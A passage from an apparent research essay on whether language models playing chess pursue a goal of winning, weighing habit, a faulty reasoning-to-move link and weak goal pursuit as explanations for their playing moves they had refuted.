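For the third change, the researcher can place the same piece of reasoning after two prompts, one in which winning counts and one in which the result doesn't matter, and ask for a move immediately. Okcu and colleagues' transplants show that this is practical. Encouragement alone isn't enough, because a model that tries harder may also reason for longer.

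On current evidence, habit and a faulty link both look like more likely explanations than weak goal pursuit. The positions were chosen to tempt a player with ordinary chess habits, and longer reasoning reduced the models' losses, which is hard to explain if they were indifferent to losing. But the causes can combine, since a weak goal would make a habit harder to override.

A move isn't goal pursuit if the player's view of the outcome had no influence on it, whatever the cause. One such move is weak evidence about the rest of the player's game. The evidence would be stronger if a model regularly played moves it had refuted, including unfamiliar ones, even after comparing them with its own reasoning, and did so just as often when winning mattered as when it didn't. Neither habit nor a faulty link would explain that pattern well, and little would remain to support the claim that the model has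 a goal of winning.
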